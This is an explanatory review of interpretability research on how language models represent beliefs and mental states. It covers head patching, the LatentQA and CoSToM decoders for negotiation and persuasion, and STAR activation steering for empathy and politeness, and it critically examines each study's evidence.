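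The researchers copied the output of one attention head at a time between matched prompts and measured how far the answer shifted. Heads in layers 29 to 35 had the largest effect when the prompts differed in whether the belief was out of date, and heads in layers 36 to 46 did when the prompts differed in the answer itself. For outdated information, the pattern of effects across all 1,920 heads for beliefs had a correlation of 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and 0.87 with the pattern for code.

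The same heads could perform different computations despite the correlation, so the researchers also tried steering. They selected 22 heads that responded to outdated beliefs and calculated the average difference in each head's output between outdated and up-to-date cases, separately for beliefs, photographs and code. They then added these differences while the model answered questions about beliefs. They measured how far the model moved towards the alternative answer, compared with a random change of the same size, in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

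| Source of the steering vectors | Shift on questions about beliefs |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | 20.9 |
| Photographs | 23.2 |
| Code | 15.6 |

Vectors from photographs changed answers about beliefs slightly more than vectors from beliefs did. Shuffling the vectors among the heads reduced the effect to less than 1 logit in either direction. Vectors from beliefs were less effective on other kinds of question. They had 68% of the effect of vectors from photographs on questions about photographs, and 36% of the effect of vectors from code on questions about code.

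The signal from these heads seems to influence where later heads attend. When the researchers removed the signal while the model processed stories about mistaken beliefs, attention moved from the truck's old location to its new one. Sahin and colleagues suggest that this general signal complements the lookback mechanism. The signal would determine whether the model should use the old value or the current one, and a lookback would then retrieve that value.

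Their experiment doesn't rule out components specialised for representing minds elsewhere in the model. It covers three simple story templates and two models, and only some of the analyses were repeated in the second, Gemma-2-27B. *Mechanist* (2026), which uses an AI system to search for mechanisms in other models, identifies heads in Pythia and OLMo that look more specialised. It calls them "belief heads", and disabling them damages performance on belief tasks. But a head that is necessary for reasoning about beliefs can be equally necessary for reasoning about photographs. Without a comparison like the one Sahin and colleagues made, the label "belief head" may reflect only the test the researchers used.

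### What a "theory of mind" vector might contain

The same caution applies to steering vectors. Suppose a researcher subtracts the activations for stories about correct beliefs from those for stories about mistaken ones, and calls the result a theory-of-mind vector. Judging by the results for Qwen, much of that vector would probably represent "this information is out of date". If the stories also differed in their verbs, the vector might include the association between "thinks" and being wrong. If the researcher instead contrasted right and wrong answers, it might represent correctness. Any of these could raise a model's score on questions about mistaken beliefs.

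The easiest check is to include characters who know the truth, since a vector that only makes the model say that people hold false beliefs will lower its score on them. Questions about photographs and code can then test whether the effect is specific to minds. A vector that passes the first check but also changes answers about photographs may still be useful, because a model can use a general mechanism and still track accurately what a character knows. However, steering that mechanism could affect unrelated tasks, such as reading a program that copies a list.

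The general account also limits what we can learn about negotiation from these story experiments. Wanting firewood doesn't involve a false belief, so a signal for outdated information has no obvious role in recognising that a negotiator wants it. The signal could matter if Alice wrongly believed Bob wanted water, or if Bob's priorities had changed since she last asked. Sahin and colleagues expect their mechanism to matter only in tasks that involve tracking a difference between two states of affairs, and they did not test desires or intentions. Evidence about those has to come from other work, such as the layer-by-layer decoding of negotiation dialogues in *CoSToM*.

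## Can a model be trained to carry mental states into negotiation and persuasion?

Li and colleagues trained the early layers of two small language models on questions about what speakers want, believe and intend, then used the models to write messages in negotiations and persuasive conversations. Human raters and model judges both scored these messages much higher for reasoning about mental states than messages from the untrained models. The advantage over other trained models was smaller, especially in how well a message fitted the conversation and advanced the speaker's goal. The experiments do not isolate what caused this advantage.

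The CoSToM method builds on LatentQA, a technique for asking questions about a model's activations in ordinary language, and on an earlier attempt to use it in negotiations.

### Asking questions about activations

A linear probe answers one fixed question, such as which item a speaker wants most. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026) replaced the probe with a decoder, a second language model that can answer any question in words. The decoder starts as a copy of the model under study. Its input is a row of placeholder tokens followed by a question. While the decoder runs, the researchers replace the placeholders' activations with activations from the model under study. They took these from layer 15 of Llama-3-8B and inserted them at the decoder's layer 0, so that nearly all of the decoder's layers could process them.

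Language models do not normally receive activations from their own middle layers as input. Earlier techniques, such as SelfIE and Patchscopes, used a decoder that had not been trained to read these activations, and its answers were unreliable. Pan and colleagues trained their decoder on 16,732 examples. In one example, a model reads "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" and the decoder, given that model's activations, has to answer "How will the assistant speak?" with "Like a pirate". In a harder test, the decoder had to help identify which of 25 scientists a model was imitating, and it was 77 percentage points more accurate than SelfIE.

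A decoder can take a shortcut on this task by recovering the word "pirate" from that word's own activation, which still contains much of it. To prevent this, the researchers sometimes withheld the activations for the instruction and supplied only those for the question about the sky. These can reveal the pirate only if the model's attention heads have already carried information about him from the instruction to the question.

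Researchers can use the same decoder to change the first model. They choose an answer the decoder should give, such as "Like a pirate", and calculate what change in the activations would make that answer more likely. LoRA adapters in the first model's lower layers then learn to produce that change. Afterwards the first model runs without the decoder.

### An earlier attempt with negotiations

In *Beyond Words*, Jafari, Hua and colleagues (2025) applied LatentQA to conversations from CaSiNo, the collection of camping negotiations. They trained decoders to state how each speaker ranked food, water and firewood, and compared them with linear probes. For Llama-3 8B, the table gives the percentage of complete rankings each method got right in 100 test conversations. Guessing among the six possible orders would be right about 17% of the time.

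| Source of activations | Probe, first speaker | Probe, second speaker | Decoder, first speaker | Decoder, second speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 | 12 | 21 | 63 | 55 |
| Layer 15 | 10 | 23 | 62 | 70 |
| Layer 25 | 18 | 28 | 43 | 28 |

The comparison favours the decoder, because it received the activations for the whole conversation while the probe received only the last token's. The decoder is also a language model, so it may have worked out the rankings itself from traces of what the speakers said. *Activation Oracles* (2025) cautions that researchers had trained earlier decoders of this kind for narrow purposes and had not studied how they performed on very different tasks.

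Jafari and colleagues then used the decoder to steer the model. They took the human label for a moment in the conversation, for example that firewood was a speaker's highest priority, and adjusted the model until the decoder gave that answer. The adjusted model then wrote the next message by itself. Three language models judged whether this message or the original model's was closer to what the person had actually written. The adjusted model's message was chosen in 63% of comparisons at one model size and 67% at the other, but the paper's abstract and discussion differ on which result belongs to the 3B model and which to the 8B.

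These results suggest that a model writes somewhat more like the human speaker when it is steered towards the right mental state. But people had labelled the mental states, so the model did not have to infer them, and the researchers did not test whether putting the same label in the prompt would work as well. Steering also made some replies worse. For example, when the human negotiator had threatened to walk away, a steered model offered help with "a hypothetical scenario". Jafari and colleagues found that steering towards an intention such as empathy could make the model ignore the earlier conversation, and that results depended heavily on the training settings.

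### How CoSToM works

CoSToM is meant to remove the need for someone to supply the right label in each new conversation. It uses two copies of a model, an encoder that reads the dialogue and a decoder that first answers questions and later writes replies. The decoder stays frozen throughout. For each training example:

1. The encoder reads the dialogue, and the program takes its activations at a chosen layer.
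2. The program patches these activations into the decoder, along with a question about mental states, such as how each speaker ranks the three items.
3. It compares the decoder's answer with the human label and calculates the error.
4. The error signal passes back through the decoder, without changing it, and into the encoder.
5. The signal updates LoRA adapters in the encoder's layers up to the chosen one. All the original weights stay as they were.

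The error, or loss, is:

L = −log P(y′ | h, q)

h stands for the encoder's activations, q for the question, y′ for the correct answer, and P for the probability the decoder gives that answer. If the decoder gives the correct ranking a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3; at 0.8, it is about 0.22. Training lowers the loss by changing the activations that the decoder receives.

Suppose Bob wants firewood but the decoder answers "water". The decoder's weights are frozen, so training can only change how the encoder represents the conversation, making the decoder more likely to answer "firewood". Li and colleagues call this connection between the two copies a "gradient bridge". The method closely resembles LatentQA's steering, except that LatentQA trains its decoder first and discards it before the model replies.

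After training, the encoder reads a new dialogue, and the decoder receives an instruction to negotiate or persuade instead of a question. The decoder has access to the conversation only through the encoder's activations. If training has made Bob's wish for firewood clearer in those activations, the decoder should be more likely to offer him some. No one has to state the wish in the prompt or choose a steering strength.

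Li and colleagues trained versions based on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 1,335 examples for negotiation and 10,355 for persuasion. The adapters are small, but training requires memory for two copies of the model.

### What the decoder could read

Before any training, Li and colleagues used steps 1 and 2 to find which layers contained information about mental states. They call this causal tracing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about the first negotiator when the encoder and decoder were both Llama-3.

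| Source of activations | Desire | Belief | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Base" | 39.8 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| Layer 0 | 37.4 | 24.1 | 12.7 |
| Layer 2 | 40.8 | 25.0 | 13.9 |
| Layer 6 | 39.0 | 23.2 | 9.3 |
| Layer 10 | 22.4 | 11.5 | 5.8 |
| Layer 15 | 8.4 | 9.6 | 7.3 |
| Layer 24 | 2.4 | 8.9 | 4.8 |

They conclude that models represent mental states mainly in their early layers, and that these representations collapse as the model gets closer to producing text. This is surprising because the experiments on stories found beliefs mostly in the middle layers.

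A simpler explanation is that the decoder recovered the text of the dialogue from the activations and inferred the answer itself. At layer 0, the activation for a word still mostly represents the word itself. If Bob writes that he really needs firewood, the early activations contain something close to that sentence. The decoder is a complete language model, so it could answer correctly from that sentence even if the encoder had not yet inferred anything about Bob.

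The scores fit this explanation well. Layer 2, the best layer for the first negotiator's desires, produced only 24 more correct answers out of 711 than layer 0. The early layers also score about the same as the "Base" row. Li and colleagues do not define this row, but it appears to show how the ordinary model scores when it reads the dialogue as text.

Pan and colleagues withheld activations to prevent this kind of shortcut. Li and colleagues do not describe a similar control, but they could have withheld the sentences in which speakers state their preferences and tested whether the decoder could recover the preferences from the activations for later words. When Pan and colleagues compared layers on their own data, layer 0 was the worst source of activations and layer 15 the best.

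Work on how models track beliefs also makes the early-layer claim less likely. Prakash and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, does not attach the markers for a person and a container to a drink until layers 33 to 38. A negotiation differs from the stories in that study, but a model would still need to connect a preference with the person who holds it, and it has done very little computation by layer 2.

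The low scores in later layers probably have more to do with the decoder than with missing information. A decoder that learned nothing from the activations should still guess some rankings correctly, if it answered in the right form. At layer 24 the decoder was right about desires only 2.4% of the time, which suggests that many of its answers were unusable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that methods using an untrained decoder have a weakness, because activations don't match the inputs the decoder expects. It describes LatentQA's training as a way to address this mismatch.

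When Jafari and colleagues trained their decoders, layer 15 usually gave the best results. In conversations about second-hand goods, a decoder for Llama-3 8B predicted the prices each side had in mind about as well from layer 25 as from layer 15, but not at all from layer 5. The supposed collapse also varies between models. In persuasion, CoSToM's untrained decoder identified the intention of the person being persuaded 8.6% of the time from layer 24 of Llama-3, and 79.5% of the time from the same layer of Qwen.

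Li and colleagues have other evidence for the early layers. They trained linear classifiers on the activations, and activations from the early layers helped most in predicting the labels. A linear classifier cannot reread a dialogue as a language model can, so rereading does not explain this result as easily. Still, particular words may be enough to predict many of the labels. The early layers contain useful evidence about mental states, but these experiments do not establish that the model has interpreted that evidence by then.

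For the persuader in Llama-3, scores peaked at layer 2 for beliefs, layer 4 for desires and layer 6 for intentions. The researchers compare this to the order in which people develop an understanding of minds. However, each peak is only about one percentage point above the next best layer, and the order is different in Qwen, where desires peak at layer 2, beliefs at layer 6 and intentions at layer 10.

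Their explanation for the low intention scores in negotiation, that intentions are more complex than desires, has a similar problem. In persuasion, the decoder identified the listener's intention correctly up to 88% of the time with Llama-3, more often than it did the listener's desires or beliefs. The negotiation questions may just be harder to score well on, because Chan and colleagues use nine intention classes that can be combined in 511 ways.

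### What training changed

After training, correct answers about the first negotiator's desires at layer 24 rose from 17 to 366 of the 711 test items (2.39% to 51.48%). Li and colleagues describe this as rescuing information that had collapsed. It could also mean that the encoder learned to put the information in a form this decoder could use, since that is what the loss measures.

There is little sign that CoSToM makes a model much better than ordinary fine-tuning does at identifying what negotiators want. Jafari and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on the same benchmark, without a second model, and it identified 50.2% of desires correctly, which is similar to CoSToM's result. Their decoder, trained as in LatentQA, identified 38.4%. The two studies may not have scored answers in exactly the same way.

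Training raised Llama-3's accuracy in identifying what the persuader wants from 51% to 99% at layer 2, another large gain that may reflect the questions as much as the method. Qwen scored 98% with no training (the "Base" row). Once a model has learned the expected form of the answer, it can probably answer correctly without close attention to the individual conversation.

### How the replies scored

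To test whether better answers led to better conversation, Li and colleagues had each system write the next message in 100 negotiations and 200 persuasive dialogues. Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-5.1 and three graduate students in language technology scored the messages from 0 to 1. The students did not know which system had written each message. The table gives the theory-of-mind scores for negotiation, with Llama-3-8B as the base model.

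| System | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-5.1 | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.081 | 0.179 | 0.165 |
| MindDial, prompted | 0.306 | 0.279 | 0.275 |
| MindDial, fine-tuned | 0.405 | 0.348 | 0.360 |
| Full-layer LoRA | 0.245 | 0.297 | 0.310 |
| LatentQA | 0.221 | 0.155 | 0.185 |
| CoSToM | 0.499 | 0.467 | 0.485 |

The two MindDial systems estimate the partner's mental state in words before replying. Full-layer LoRA trains adapters throughout the model instead of only in its early layers. All the trained systems used the same data.

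Every judge gave CoSToM the highest theory-of-mind score. Llama-3.3-70B scored it about six times as high as the untrained model, while GPT-5.1 and the human raters scored it a little under three times as high. The gains were larger with Qwen, for which the human raters' scores rose from 0.140 to 0.565. In persuasion, their scores rose from 0.165 to 0.715 with Llama-3 and from 0.145 to 0.760 with Qwen.

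The other two scores measure whether a message fits the dialogue and whether it uses an effective strategy. The fine-tuned systems come much closer on both, as these results for negotiation with Llama-3 show.

| System | Coherence, GPT-5.1 | Coherence, human | Strategy, GPT-5.1 | Strategy, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.441 | 0.430 | 0.472 | 0.460 |
| MindDial, prompted | 0.528 | 0.510 | 0.464 | 0.475 |
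| MindDial, fine-tuned | 0.542 | 0.545 | 0.507 | 0.515 |
| Full-layer LoRA | 0.542 | 0.535 | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| LatentQA | 0.326 | 0.340 | 0.302 | 0.315 |
| CoSToM | 0.524 | 0.580 | 0.571 | 0.595 |

GPT-5.1 scored both fine-tuned MindDial and full-layer LoRA above CoSToM on coherence, and full-layer LoRA slightly above CoSToM on strategy. The human raters preferred CoSToM on both measures, by 0.035 over the next best system. In persuasion with Llama-3, GPT-5.1 gave full-layer LoRA 0.864 for coherence and CoSToM 0.807, while the human raters gave CoSToM a slightly higher score, 0.805 to 0.790. With Qwen, CoSToM scored highest on all three measures in both tasks.

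Small differences between systems deserve little weight because Li and colleagues used one random seed and give no margins of error. Another training run might change the order of systems with close scores. The human raters agreed fairly well with one another (Fleiss's kappa between 0.68 and 0.81), but the model judges sometimes differed widely. For the coherence of CoSToM's Qwen-based negotiation replies, the average score was 0.842 from Llama-3.3-70B, 0.528 from GPT-5.1 and 0.710 from the human raters.

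The persuasion results may also contain an error. Llama-3.3-70B's three scores for the Llama-based version of fine-tuned MindDial match those for the Qwen-based version to three decimal places. Two different models are very unlikely to produce such a match across 200 dialogues, so one set of scores was probably copied by mistake. Such an error would not affect the human scores, in which CoSToM beats both versions.

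### What earned a high score

Under the negotiation rubric, a reply without psychological language scores zero for theory of mind, however sensible its offer. An accurate reply with indirect phrasing, such as "I understand", scores only 0.8. Llama-3.3-70B gave the untrained Qwen model's replies an average of 0.017, so nearly all of them must have scored at or close to zero. Some may have been reasonable offers that did not mention what the other person thought or wanted.

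The human raters used the same rubric as the model judges, so their agreement doesn't show whether CoSToM improved how the model uses mental states or mainly how it talks about them. The strategy score depends less on psychological phrasing. In negotiation with Llama-3, the human raters scored CoSToM above full-layer LoRA by 0.175 on theory of mind but only 0.035 on strategy. CoSToM's strategy score was still 0.135 higher than the untrained model's, so the replies probably improved in substance too.

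A more direct test would compare each offer with the priorities labelled in the benchmark. For example, if Bob most wants firewood, an evaluator can check whether the message offers him any, however it is worded.

The published persuasion example has a different problem, which is that CoSToM presumably made up a friend. Alice is unsure about buying an electric violin and asks what other professional violinists think. CoSToM's reply acknowledges that many players are attached to wooden violins, then mentions a friend who is a classical violinist. This friend does not appear in the lines of dialogue that Li and colleagues reproduce. They present the reply as an example of accurate theory of mind and empathy. The persuasion rubric gives credit for emotional stories and expert opinions but has no separate score for whether they are true.

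Some of the researchers' criticisms of the other replies are more convincing than others. The LatentQA system clearly makes a mistake when it switches from violins to electric guitars. The researchers also label full-layer LoRA's phrase "Many professional violinists, like yourself" an identity hallucination, but Alice had asked about "other professional violinists", so it is reasonable to think she might be one.

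### The reminder in the prompt

CoSToM is meant to make the decoder consider the other agent's mental state without a reminder, but its sample negotiation prompt still contains one. That prompt also includes an instruction to reply "in a way that shows you understand their perspective", and the persuasion prompt includes an instruction to infer the listener's mental state before writing. Both prompts encourage the kind of language that earns a high theory-of-mind score.

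The appendix describes giving the untrained baseline both the dialogue and "the instruction prompt", which suggests that it received the same reminder. If so, the comparison with CoSToM is fair, but the untrained model's low scores are hard to reconcile with the firewood illustration, where a reminder is enough to produce a sensible offer. If the baseline received a more general instruction, some of CoSToM's advantage could come from its prompt. Testing both systems with and without the reminder would show how much each depends on it.

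### Steering, training or a second model

CoSToM differs from an ordinary model in at least three ways, any of which could affect the scores. Its encoder was trained on mental-state labels, this training changed only early layers, and a second copy of the model writes the reply.

The effect of the second copy is the easiest to test. Researchers could run the same encoder and decoder without trained adapters and have the decoder write replies from the encoder's activations. Li and colleagues report how well this untrained pair answers questions, but not how well it negotiates or persuades. It might do worse than a single model because the decoder receives the conversation in an unusual form. If so, training contributes even more than the scores indicate. Or separating the dialogue from the instruction might help even without training.

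The comparison with full-layer LoRA is hard to interpret because the paper describes that system in two different ways. In the main text, it has adapters in the early encoder layers and in every decoder layer, which implies two copies of the model. The appendix lists it as a single model that reads the dialogue and instruction together. If the main text is right, the comparison mainly tests whether it is better to leave the decoder frozen. If the appendix is right, CoSToM differs from full-layer LoRA both in which layers it trains and in how many copies of the model it uses.

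Li and colleagues take CoSToM's higher theory-of-mind scores as evidence that social reasoning is localised in particular layers. They suggest that training every layer adds noise or overwrites useful features. But full-layer LoRA produced coherent replies, so there is little sign of general damage. To support localisation, they would need to show that training a similar number of middle or late layers by the same method works less well.

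The LatentQA baseline is also a poor guide to what LatentQA can do. Jafari and colleagues used the decoder only to adjust the original model, which then wrote the replies. Li and colleagues trained the decoder to answer questions and then had it write the messages itself. This change of task may explain the baseline's low scores with Llama-3. The baseline did much better with Qwen in persuasion, where human raters gave it 0.640 for theory of mind, about the same as fine-tuned MindDial.

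Much of the gain most likely comes from training on mental-state labels. Fine-tuning also improved MindDial, most clearly in persuasion, where its human theory-of-mind score with Llama-3 rose from 0.385 to 0.590. CoSToM scored 0.715, so its design may add something, but which part is responsible cannot be determined from these comparisons.

### From one task to another

Li and colleagues call CoSToM a plug-and-play module that generalises across social tasks. They tested it on both negotiation and persuasion, but do not report training a module on one and using it on the other, so it is unclear whether what an encoder learns from negotiation would help with persuasion. They also acknowledge that the method's value in other social settings remains largely unexplored. They do show that training on questions can improve replies within the same kind of dialogue, which is useful because better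 scores on questions do not always lead to better conversation.

The replies are also single messages in conversations between two people. The researchers chose a quarter of the test cases from the beginning of dialogues, half from the middle and a quarter from the end. The judges scored each message, but nobody answered it, so the experiment could not measure whether the negotiators reached a deal, how much each side gained, or whether the model changed its approach when its first guess was wrong.

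A high strategy score may not lead to a good outcome. A balanced offer can still fail if the other negotiator rejects it, and an agent that reads its partner correctly in one message may misread the next. In *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2026) report that their agents adapted more strategically over the course of an interaction and maintained better relationships with their partners. A comparable test of CoSToM would let two agents finish the camping negotiation and score the final division of supplies against both sides' private priorities.

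## Can empathy, politeness and warmth be added as directions?

Adding a vector to a model's activations can make its replies sound more supportive, more polite or more distant. There is much less evidence that it makes them more effective, for example at helping someone who is upset or getting a better price.

The most detailed attempt is STAR (Steering via Attribution and Representation), which Chebrolu and colleagues released in November 2025 and revised in March 2026. They used it to steer Llama-3.1-8B in emotional conversations and in bargaining over second-hand goods. Human raters scored its single replies higher than those from two other methods. The claims about longer conversations are much weaker. In the bargaining, STAR changed the buyer's manners far more than the deals.

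### Finding where to add the vector

STAR uses attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching, to search for the layer and tokens that most influence a trait. It then adds a vector only there.

Chebrolu and colleagues used 64 short dialogues that stop just before a revealing word. In one, Person A says that floods destroyed entire villages, and Person B's reply begins "That's". The supportive next word is "devastating". In a contrasting example, Person A says that a child was killed in the protests, and the next word is "fine". With this pair, the method would work as follows:

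1. The model reads the flood dialogue up to "That's", and the researchers save its activations.
2. The model reads the other dialogue up to the same point. The researchers subtract the logit for "fine" from the logit for "devastating".
3. They calculate the gradient, which is how much this difference would change if each number in the activations rose slightly.
4. For each attention head, they estimate what would happen if its output from the first run replaced its output from the second.

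The estimate is:

effect ≈ (a₁ − a₂) · g

Here a₁ and a₂ are the head's outputs in the first and second runs, and g is the gradient. Suppose each output has two numbers, with a₁ − a₂ = (0.5, −0.2) and g = (2, 1). The estimated effect is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, so copying the output would multiply the odds of "devastating" over "fine" by about 2.2.

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, and ordinary patching would need a separate run for each. Attribution patching estimates all their effects from two runs and one gradient calculation. These estimates are less accurate because the formula assumes that a large change has the same effect per unit as a very small one.

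Both example dialogues contain terrible news, so the two runs differ in the events described as well as in any tendency towards a sympathetic reply. A head that mainly carries information about floods could score highly because "devastating" suits a flood.

### Are the early layers the right place?

The researchers added up the scores of the heads in each layer and picked the layer with the highest total.

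| Behaviour | Layer | Tokens to steer |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 2 | Last 15 |
| Talking about one's own feelings | 3 | Last 15 |
| Making a counter-offer | 2 | All |
| Politeness in bargaining | 4 | All |

These layers won by clear margins. Their totals ranged from 2.94 to 4.12, and each was at least 1.78 ahead of the runner-up.

The 15-token span is less informative because it may only reflect the layout of the probes. Each emotional probe was 50 tokens long, and the first 35 contained an instruction. Llama processes text in order, so if the instruction was the same in both runs, those 35 tokens would have had identical activations and the method would necessarily have scored them zero. Chebrolu and colleagues instead take the span as a sign that empathy depends on the immediate conversation.

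Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, give a reason to doubt the early layers too. They steered the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B at every fourth layer from 3 to 31. An automatic classifier scored the replies from 0 to 2 on each of three parts of supportive empathy. The table gives average scores at a steering strength of 2, with a separate vector for each part.

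| Part of empathy | Unsteered | Layer 3 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing warmth or concern | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Showing an understanding of the person's experience | 0.46 | 0.48 | 1.54 |
| Asking about that experience | 0.15 | 0.24 | 1.08 |

Steering at layer 3 barely changed the scores, while layer 15 gave the most dependable results across three models. Ha and colleagues built their vectors from different texts and added them only to the latest token, so layer 2 could still suit STAR. However, a layer that strongly affects the choice of one adjective may be a poor place to steer a whole reply. Testing STAR at a middle layer would help settle this, but Chebrolu and colleagues do not report doing so.

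### How much to add

For emotional support, STAR computes its vector at the chosen layer from the sympathetic and dismissive texts described in the first section. Chebrolu and colleagues chose the vector's strength by generating replies to 100 dialogues and measuring the probability that a classifier gave to positive sentiment, as well as perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model. A perplexity of 18 is like choosing among 18 equally likely tokens at each step.

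| Steering strength | Positive sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 20 |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 55 |
| 2.5 | 0.96 | 90 |
| 4.0 | Below 0.96 | 450 |

Raising the steering strength from their chosen 2.0 to 2.5 increased sentiment by only 0.04 but perplexity by 64%. They call the drawback at 2.0 moderate, but perplexity had already tripled at that strength. An apt reply can be unpredictable, so the tripling does not prove that the text was three times worse, but it suggests that the steered model was writing sentences it would rarely write without steering.

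Positive sentiment is also a questionable measure of support. "That's devastating" is a good response to news of a flood, but it contains a very negative word. Searching for the most positive replies could favour a vector that makes the model cheerful when that would be hurtful.

### What readers preferred

Three annotators rated 88 single replies from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced each one. The overall score averages content, fit with the conversation, emotional quality and naturalness. The last column gives the p-value for the comparison with STAR, adjusted for 30 comparisons. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

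| Method | Replies | Emotional quality | Overall | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | 46 | 3.50 | 3.53 | |
| Steering everywhere | 17 | 2.61 | 2.76 | 0.031 |
| Unsteered | 13 | 2.38 | 2.54 | 0.115 |
| Prompted to be supportive | 12 | 2.22 | 2.20 | 0.026 |

STAR scored highest on every measure, and its lead of about one point on a five-point scale is large. But its advantage over the unsteered replies, of which there were only 13, was not significant after the adjustment. The result is encouraging evidence that STAR improves replies, and a larger sample might confirm it.

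The comparison with steering everywhere varies the total strength of the steering as well as its location. Steering everywhere adds the vector at every layer and token, and the paper's formula uses the same strength at each layer as STAR. These additions build up in the residual stream, so the model receives up to 32 additions instead of STAR's one. Steering everywhere may have done worse because the total strength was too high. A fairer comparison would tune its strength separately, or steer at one layer chosen at random.

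The prompted replies were surprisingly bad, and in the strength test the prompt changed neither sentiment nor perplexity. One possible reason is that Chebrolu and colleagues steered the base version of Llama, which isn't trained to follow instructions, so a paragraph asking it to be supportive might have little effect. They call the model Llama-3.1-8B, without the "Instruct" they include in the name of its conversation partner, Mistral-7B-Instruct. Ha and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of Llama, and a one-sentence prompt raised its score for warmth or concern from 0.94 to 1.39.

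The automatic measures showed much smaller changes across 11,002 dialogues. STAR raised the share of replies expressing gratitude by about two percentage points and a word-based empathy score by just over 0.01. With so many dialogues, even differences this small were statistically significant.

### Does the effect grow over a conversation?

Chebrolu and colleagues report that STAR's effect on politeness is about 20 times larger in longer conversations. In these conversations, Mistral plays a friend with a problem and Llama replies twice. The researchers steered both replies, only the first, only the second, or neither.

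The reported growth is measured against a baseline in which 33% of replies were positive and 19% expressed gratitude, but the conversations with no steering were also far above that baseline. Positive sentiment reached about 78% whether the researchers steered both replies or neither. Gratitude rose to between 64% and 68% in those two conditions, so steering can account for at most about four points of a rise of up to 49. The paper describes the baseline as unsteered but plots the unsteered conversations separately, and it does not explain why the two differ so much.

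Most of the increase therefore has another cause. Mistral had instructions to open up when Llama was supportive, and its friendly messages may have drawn friendly replies from Llama. The sentiment result is not evidence that steering grew stronger as the conversation went on.

Human ratings don't support the claim either. Conversations with two steered replies scored 3.44 overall and those with none scored 3.08, but none of the 50 comparisons between conditions was significant (adjusted p of at least 0.97). Chebrolu and colleagues found the highest naturalness score, 3.88, in conversations where they steered only the first reply. They attribute this to "representational momentum", the persistence of a steered behaviour after the steering stops, but the score comes from 20 conversations and the difference could easily be due to chance.

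The paper's own negotiation results are evidence against this. Steering raised the share of buyers' messages that expressed gratitude by 29 percentage points in single replies and by 33 points in longer exchanges, far from a twentyfold increase. The paper concludes in an appendix that the effect does not compound across turns, although its main text presents compounding as a central finding.

### Politer buyers, similar deals

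The negotiation experiments use Craigslist Bargain, a collection of conversations between buyers and sellers of second-hand goods. Llama played the buyer and Mistral the seller. Here STAR selects the whole prompt as its span, so it differs from steering everywhere only in that it is limited to particular layers. The table shows results for single replies in 5,155 negotiations. The first six rows give the percentage of buyers' messages with each feature.

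| Measure | Unsteered | Prompted | Steering everywhere | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 15 | 38 | 41 | 44 |
| Hedging | 22 | 33 | 31 | 41 |
| Apologising | 8 | 18 | 20 | 31 |
| Indirect requests | 11 | 24 | 33 | 37 |
| Directness | 48 | 30 | 22 | 19 |
| Dismissiveness | 23 | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Agreement rate | 3.50 | 4.08 | 4.05 | 4.20 |
| Price improvement for the buyer (%) | −0.31 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

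STAR made the buyer much more polite than the unsteered model, and all six differences in language were significant. Its lead over a simple prompt was smaller, and significant only for apologies, indirect requests and directness. A higher number in this table does not always mean a better negotiator, since apologising in 31% of messages may not help someone buy a used sofa.

The agreement rate did not change significantly in any comparison. Price improvement measures how far the final price fell below the one in the original human negotiation. For an item that originally sold for $100, the steered buyer would pay about $99.48 and the unsteered buyer $100.31. This price difference was STAR's only significant effect on an outcome. The difference was not significant in the comparison with the prompted buyer or in the longer negotiations, where the price improvement was 0.71% with steering and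 0.25% without.

The paper reports two sets of agreement rates that cannot describe the same measure under similar conditions, and it doesn't explain the gap. On the 100 validation dialogues used to choose a strength, the rate rose from 0.41 to 0.78. In the tests it was about 4, which presumably means 4%. The researchers detected agreements by searching for keywords in the seller's last message, a method that may have missed many.

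The contrasting texts also mix courtesy with concession. In the cooperative example for counter-offers, the buyer asks whether the seller would consider "somewhere around $70". In the uncooperative one, the buyer offers $60 and refuses to go higher. The cooperative buyer is therefore friendlier but also offers about $10 more. A better contrast would vary the tone and keep the offer fixed.

Steering by addition may be less effective when helping someone conflicts with the agent's task. In *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, Cadile (2025) reports this result for scenarios in which an agent has to sacrifice its assigned goal to help a distressed user. The agent can write a sympathetic sentence without giving up its goal, but to help the user it has to decide to stop working.

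### When warmth misses the moment

At its best, STAR produced short and fitting replies. "Sorry, I forgot about your class" got full marks for naturalness as an apology to a friend. Chebrolu and colleagues also identify three ways in which steered replies went wrong:

- **Repetition.** One speaker asked the other not to brush off a question. The steered reply was "But I am ok. I'm just tired out", which repeated that speaker's previous message word for word.
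- **Invented context.** A friend was sending updates about beach plans. The reply brought in an unrelated story about some men who had been drinking all day.
- **Excessive warmth.** In a casual exchange about who was going sledding, the reply included "You have grown up into such an amazing person."

The formula helps explain the last of these. In the toy example from the first section, the first number in an activation stood for supportiveness, and steering added 2 to it. Suppose the model's activation is (1, 0.5) after bad news and (0, 0.5) after a message about sledding. Steering changes these to (3, 0.5) and (2, 0.5), so the sledding reply gets more supportiveness than the model would normally give to someone with bad news.

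The vector and its strength do not depend on whether a message needs sympathy. Later layers still combine the added vector with information from the conversation, so its effect can vary between replies. The contrasting texts used to find the vector differ in whether the reply is supportive or dismissive, and they include no situations where support would be strange.

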